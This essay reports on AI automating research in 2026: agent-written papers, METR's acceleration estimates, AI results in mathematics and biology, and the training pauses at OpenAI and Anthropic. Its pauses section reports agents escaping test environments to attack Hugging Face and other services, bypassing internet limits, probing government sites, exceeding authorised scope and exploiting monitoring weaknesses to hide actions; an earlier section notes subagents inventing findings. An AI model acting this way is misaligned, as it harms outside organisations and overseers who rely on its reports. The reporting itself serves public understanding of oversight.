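Most outside tests of AI research measure only part of the work. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and tries to reproduce the results. The test doesn't cover choosing the question, designing the study or judging whether the answer is worth publishing. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks of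 this kind may not reflect how far laboratories have automated their research. They proposed also tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

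Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a third method, called a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper, then asked people who had written the paper to grade the agent's work as conference reviewers. The agent could not have found the answer online or learned it in training, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

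They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the characters, or personas, that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from a team that included a researcher at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task for this second paper was to design a detector for new data that differed from the data such a model had been built to handle. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach and helped set a sufficient budget.

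Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had its own computer, open access to the web, graphics processors for experiments, $3,000 to spend on the model and a deadline of five days. It could delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times, to repair a fault in the software that ran the agent, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a rewrite because the papers were unreadable.

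On a scale from 1 to 6, reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 (reject) and the detector paper a 1 (strong reject). David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre". Viet Nguyen objected that the detector paper's agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

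The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran real experiments that used hundreds of hours of processor time. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

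The agents lacked judgement about what to do when those ideas failed. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly because of small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

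The AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts considered decisive, but they listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues saw a possible route to faster progress. If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, a laboratory could use its judgments to train better researchers. This would weaken Ord's doubt about progress on tasks whose results no program can check. The experiment could not show whether AI reviewers can make this distinction, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

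The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence did not support them. On five occasions a subordinate agent invented or misreported a finding, and the main agent caught it each time.

To check whether the software around the model had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's system for running agents. The new agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement on the artificial ones, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days and could do nothing for the remaining time, nearly 100 hours.

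Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of a weak accept or better, and their median estimate was 30%. At that rate, two independent attempts would both fail about half the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team disclosed that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, the pattern of failure recurred in all the runs, and the reviewers objected more to the agents' reasoning than to their approach.

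The models tested are a more serious limitation. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had restricted its abilities in AI research, and both laboratories have since released better models. It is also unclear how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions. Much of it may come from improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. If so, AI could do most of the work of building its successors without the judgement these agents lacked, but people would still have to choose which scores to improve.

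The most informative result for claim 1 is that the agents were poor at choosing a method and at deciding when an answer was good enough, which are two of the three parts of technological leadership. People had given them the problem but left both of these decisions to the agents.

### Twice the pace, under human direction

Agents that handle the engineering could speed up research even while people supply the judgement. The early evidence for this came largely from asking staff. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR objected to the size and framing of the staff survey. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

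By October, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Even accurate answers would not measure how fast the company's research is moving. If, for example, half the time behind each advance goes into work that staff now do twelve times as fast, and the other half into experiments that take as long as before, progress would be about 1.85 times as fast.

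Estimates differ on how much productivity gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that this estimate was far too high and guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

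METR then examined whether the models themselves were improving faster. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and the scores of unreleased models. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

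The main measurement combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. This is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has partly been catching up, but it may be too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models to do well on these benchmarks.

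Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported two further reasons METR gave for caution. Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and the benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check. The second reason helps reconcile METR's finding with the rejected papers, because models can improve rapidly at tasks with a clear answer while remaining poor at deciding which questions are worth answering.

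Anthropic's estimates had been somewhat lower. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The company gave a figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

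METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration had not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Globaia reported an AI Futures Project calculation that, on those figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The researchers METR interviewed used AI mostly as an assistant. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although they saw "signs of life". Anthropic's research could therefore double in speed with people still directing it.

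An intelligence explosion would require the acceleration to continue, with each improvement speeding up the next. A single jump to a faster but steady pace fits the data equally well, as Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman argued in the publication Scheme. One year at double speed does not show whether the extra research outweighs the increasing difficulty of the problems. Norman and colleagues also considered whether one unusually large training run had caused the jump, in which case the real acceleration would be a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. METR's finding about training compute counts against this. In thezvi's view, the unreleased models do too, because they continue to improve too quickly to fit a single step followed by the old rate of progress, though the public models alone could fit that pattern. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence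 in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic. The company also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,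 had already criticised how far the public evidence depends on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. It also warned that an intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

This uncertainty affects human control as well as forecasting. Anthropic's safety policy uses the acceleration of research as a warning sign, which is useful only if people notice it in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's mid-July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold, almost four months before the review appeared.

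## AI results in mathematics and biology

The evidence so far concerns AI research, but claim 1 is about technology as a whole. AI could do most of the work of building its successors and still contribute little to medicine or engineering. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI announced hundreds of new results in mathematics, and Anthropic announced a new enzyme system. Whether AI led this work depends on who chose the problem, who did the work and who checked it. It also matters whether people could have produced these results without AI.

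### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another claims to prove a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, while the new result would only rule out zeros with real part greater than 7/8.

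The model apparently did most of the mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten earlier results in August, credited the arguments to the company's AI system and said that staff had helped prepare the manuscripts. For the October release, OpenAI said that each result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking on average. That average presumably leaves out the attempts that produced no result.

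It is less clear who chose the problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 of them in an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough. But several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because these were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). It has not published the prompts.

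If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to do one of the things that claim 1 requires and that the laboratories' own measures hardly show. This would still be a limited form of leadership, because a model can generate thousands of questions and keep the ones it manages to answer without being able to tell which were worth asking, and because OpenAI, not the model, decided what to publish.

The August results suggest that choosing the question matters a great deal. After OpenAI announced them, two models that were already available proved one of the ten, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. The blogger thezvi concluded in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model the right question. However, the later attempts had an advantage, because knowing that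 a proof exists is a hint.

About 42% of the main results in the October release come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A proof either passes or fails this check, so readers do not need to trust the model. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is important, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when covering the August results. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

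Within a day of releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs and others to correct statements or citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found the problem, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. Few people could have read more than a handful of the papers in one day, so the three withdrawals may understate the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

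Even specialists find the papers difficult to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Others were more impressed. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at did a better job of citing earlier work, and Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics.

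When Lean verifies a proof, mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without understanding why. This is a mild version of Jack Clark's worry that people will lack the instincts to assess AI's research. Mathematicians could still reject a false proof, but they would find it harder to decide what to study next, which usually depends on seeing why an argument works.

### A fixed list of open problems

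Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If each of the 372 groups answered one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. Without the full list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones. In August OpenAI had not yet disclosed how many problems it had tried, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticised.

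An independent list of problems, fixed in advance, avoids this difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides one, drawn from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

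Bloom had reason to insist on clear rules. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5's literature search was useful, but it had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

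For the new test, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could use a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and separate software checked that it had proved the exact statement Epoch AI had set. Most of these statements came from an existing public collection, and Bloom reviewed the ones that Epoch wrote. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

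By 29 October, the number of problems solved by anyone, with or without AI, had risen to 17. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This is the best outside evidence that the release contains important new mathematics, because Bloom chose the problems before OpenAI published its answers. The difference between two and 17 doesn't measure how much better the unreleased model is than Astra, because several solvers contributed to the 17 and OpenAI did not have to keep to Epoch's budget.

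People had not solved any of these problems by August, and Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. AI therefore seems to have done work that people could not have done as quickly. But Erdős or other mathematicians had posed the questions, Bloom had selected them, and Epoch had defined what counted as an answer, so the work counts as execution of a very high standard under the definition used for claim 1.

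People may already be close to solving an unsolved problem. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours, plus 17 for formalisation and checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation were true, some of the most important work would not be included in the 88 hours.

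### The disputed enzyme system

A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement of 23 September. The company had set up a biology group with its own laboratory in the spring. Its scientists asked Claude to search a large database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many laboratory uses. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) stressed that the scientists had given only high-level direction.

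In about 21 hours, some 950 Claude agents found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme reverse transcriptase, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems, and chose 20 for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences next to a gene for the enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named this system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

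People chose the family of enzymes, and the agents decided which leads to follow within it. This comes closer to leadership than solving a problem from a list, because no one had told the agents to look for repeats. One agent noticed the repeats by reading the raw DNA. Conventional software can miss unexpected patterns because it sorts genes by features that researchers specify beforehand.

Anthropic later gave the same sequences to seven of its models. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). In 39% of its attempts, that model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. Whether a model noticed the anomaly thus depended heavily on how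 people had set up the task.

Human scientists checked the finding by reanalysing data from a 2022 infection experiment, and found that the repeated region produced many small RNA molecules. They then put the region into *E. coli* bacteria and saw small RNAs again. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), they had not shown that the supposed enzyme works as one or that it uses these RNAs, and they did not know what the system does. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the finding "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, considered the results preliminary.

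Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same sequences. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he called the discovery "essentially the same finding". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. This raised the possibility that his conversations had helped the model, but Anthropic denied that they had.

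The test with seven models makes the independent explanation plausible, since a capable model can detect the repeats when given the DNA. But something Claude had learned earlier could still have made an agent more likely to look there or to treat the pattern as interesting. Settling that would require finding out whether Mestre's material entered the model's training data, and Anthropic holds the relevant records.

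Even if Claude found the system independently, Mestre's account suggests that scientists could reach it while directing the research themselves. He used Claude extensively in his doctoral work, so his account doesn't show that they could have done so without AI. Other researchers had come part of the way without it. In 2021 a team published the genome of one of these viruses and identified the enzyme, but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, a team that included Stanford researchers reported using a model trained only on DNA to find a similar arrangement beside a different family of enzymes. AI clearly shortened the search, but the case that it made an otherwise unlikely discovery is much weaker than for the Erdős problems.

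### Waiting for experiments

The agents searched the database in less than a day, but learning what ART does will take further experiments. This difference in speed affects how far the rapid progress in mathematics can spread to other fields. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent discoveries made with AI came from areas where verification is relatively fast. A computer can test code or check a formal proof on its own, but it cannot determine that way whether a drug harms the liver after a year of use.

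Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve. If AI reduced the design time to a day, patients would still wait eight years. AI could also propose a hundred times as many drugs, but hospitals would not have enough patients for all the trials. Enterprise DNA (2026), a site for business users of AI, reported that, as of August 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full approval from the American regulator.

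Other technologies face similar delays. To learn whether a new battery lasts ten years, engineers must charge and discharge it thousands of times, or use a faster test already checked against normal ageing. A new alloy may need ore from a mine that still has to be permitted and built. These slow fields would delay the point at which AI leads technology as a whole. They would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, since the NBER simulation reached a singularity with little automation of research outside software.

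One reply is that AI can make experiments more productive. If better design raises the share of drug candidates that succeed in trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials yields twice as many drugs, even though each still takes eight years. Laboratories can also automate much of the physical work. Adaptyv Bio, a testing company with a commercial interest in the idea, describes a loop in which AI designs thousands of molecules, an automated laboratory measures them, and the AI uses the results to design the next batch.

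Some evidence supports the first half of that loop. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. The designs worked for 14 of 15 targets in tests by two outside laboratories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, although Anthropic reported the results itself. Some targets came from six design contests. Claude had access to earlier entries in four of them, but Anthropic had told it not to start from existing binders, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*.

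Good binders could spare researchers many failed experiments at an early stage. Strong binding is only weak evidence of success in trials, because a protein can bind its target well and still be toxic or useless as a treatment. Anthropic called a strong binder only the first step towards a drug. When it announced its drug discovery programme, it did not say what it would do with promising candidates, according to R&D World. A pharmaceutical company would begin clinical trials at that stage.

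Anthropic has also not automated much of its laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that people carried out all the experiments on the enzyme system, though Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not rule out letting Claude operate equipment in future. Robots could run more tests at once and work through the night, but they could not make a disease progress faster in a patient.

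Governments can change how long permits take. A drug regulator could use AI to review an application in a day instead of months, and a planning office could do the same with an application for a mine. If officials no longer examined applications themselves, technology would develop faster partly because the state had given up one of its ways of stopping it.

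## The training pauses of 2026

Unlike a new drug or a mine, an AI training run in 2026 did not need approval from any American agency, and the power to stop one lay with the company running it. OpenAI and Anthropic both used that power that year. If companies could do so whenever they saw a reason to, Claim 2, that development has outrun human direction, would look weak.

### OpenAI stops twice

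In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI first stopped its most advanced research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then checked each job before letting it resume. The company also suspended reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended. The largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

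OpenAI's second reason for caution was Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August the company had concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, a level of capability its safety framework calls "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, although the model had no part in the July attack, and that, according to a White House official, the company voluntarily told the administration about the delay. OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards good enough for release. At that point OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

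The second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the suspension on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to those websites. But in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company gave the incident of 20 September as the reason. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running.

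On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra's good behaviour apparently did not fully carry over to the next version, so developers may find a new reason to stop with each new model.

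OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with its research models cut off from the internet. The pause had begun on 20 September and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to think that training of its best models was still paused. OpenAI also continued to release models, and by early December the GPT-6 family included Sol 6.2, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

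### Anthropic's two delays

In late July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security evaluations. In mid-August it still insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

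No incident prompted the second delay. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with the progress by January. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

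### How long the incidents went unnoticed

People can stop a run only if they know something is wrong with it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. At the time, its monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools.

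Anthropic took longer to disclose its intrusions, which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It did so on 30 July, after reviewing the records of more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

OpenAI's agents visited US government sites during the summer, and the public learned of it in late September. In one incident, involving the Department of Education, they retrieved only public information, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into one of the department's websites. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In Australia, agents being tested reached a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on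 superintelligence* (2026) calls the American and Australian incidents hacks, a stronger description than OpenAI gave of the American ones.

By September OpenAI was detecting incidents much faster. Its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the incident on 20 September, and staff received it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause a run within 30 minutes if it was flagged for a serious breach, unless they could show the alarm was false. By November it had built a central system that halts any research run within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

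There may also be incidents that nobody has found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but only a handful of cases made the news.

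### What the pauses cost

The pauses are good evidence that companies can still stop their own systems, because runs ended when staff ordered them to. Forkast called the August pause the first time a leading laboratory had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns. OpenAI also accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored.

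The same events support a less reassuring reading. Each pause was voluntary, covered only part of the company's work and lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI stopped only after its agents had already crossed a boundary. Anthropic's delay in November did not follow a similar incident, but it is harder to verify. Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. It still accepted that the company had postponed something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

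Withholding a model from release can protect the public from it, but this slows development even less than pausing training does, because the company can still use the model to build the next one. The Indian Express noted that Anthropic had not released the models that sped up its research in 2026.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that longer pauses are possible. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer that pauses alone lets others move ahead. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reasoning resembles Vinge's argument that banning a technology only ensures that someone else gets it first.

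If the argument were strictly true, nobody would have stopped, but in 2026 both companies stopped some of their work without waiting for the other to agree. A weaker version, that nobody can stop for long without falling behind, fits the evidence better. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By this reasoning, a company acting alone can stop only for as long as its lead lasts. If a safety problem took two years to solve, the company would have to resume before it had a solution or fall behind.

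Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's estimate, probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Investors do not seem to have minded the later delay. Amodei announced it eleven days after Anthropic was listed on the stock exchange, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise is weak evidence that markets reward caution, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

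### Attempts to slow down together

A longer pause would require rivals to pause too, either voluntarily or under government orders. After the July incidents, more than 1,000 technology workers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders urged the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, according to B360 Nepal.

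On 12 September Amodei took up the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever others did, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call for a slowdown. President Donald Trump opposed it, as did Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI.

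On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of these provisions limits how fast a company may develop its models. Anthropic's research was speeding up, and METR was at the company measuring the acceleration when Amodei published his essay.

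The proposal to embed evaluators has advanced further than the others. Anthropic said in October that a METR team had received employee-like access, which let the team see roughly what staff see. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said this arrangement was separate from METR's study of the speed-up. For that study, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on that material. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories had not delivered the full access they had promised, because they also had intellectual property to protect. Even with full access, evaluators could warn the public that a training run was dangerous but could not stop it.

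Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November along with the news of the delay, asked Congress to let a regulator block the training or release of models that passed a set level of capability without matching safeguards. It also proposed that companies be barred from using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days, a period the regulator could extend. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety research. The company decides what counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches objected to this.

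Hours later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of each level of capability before moving to it, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. They did not say who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

Some critics see the push for regulation as self-serving. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a leading firm shapes the rules to keep competitors out. The suspicion grew in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in the open.

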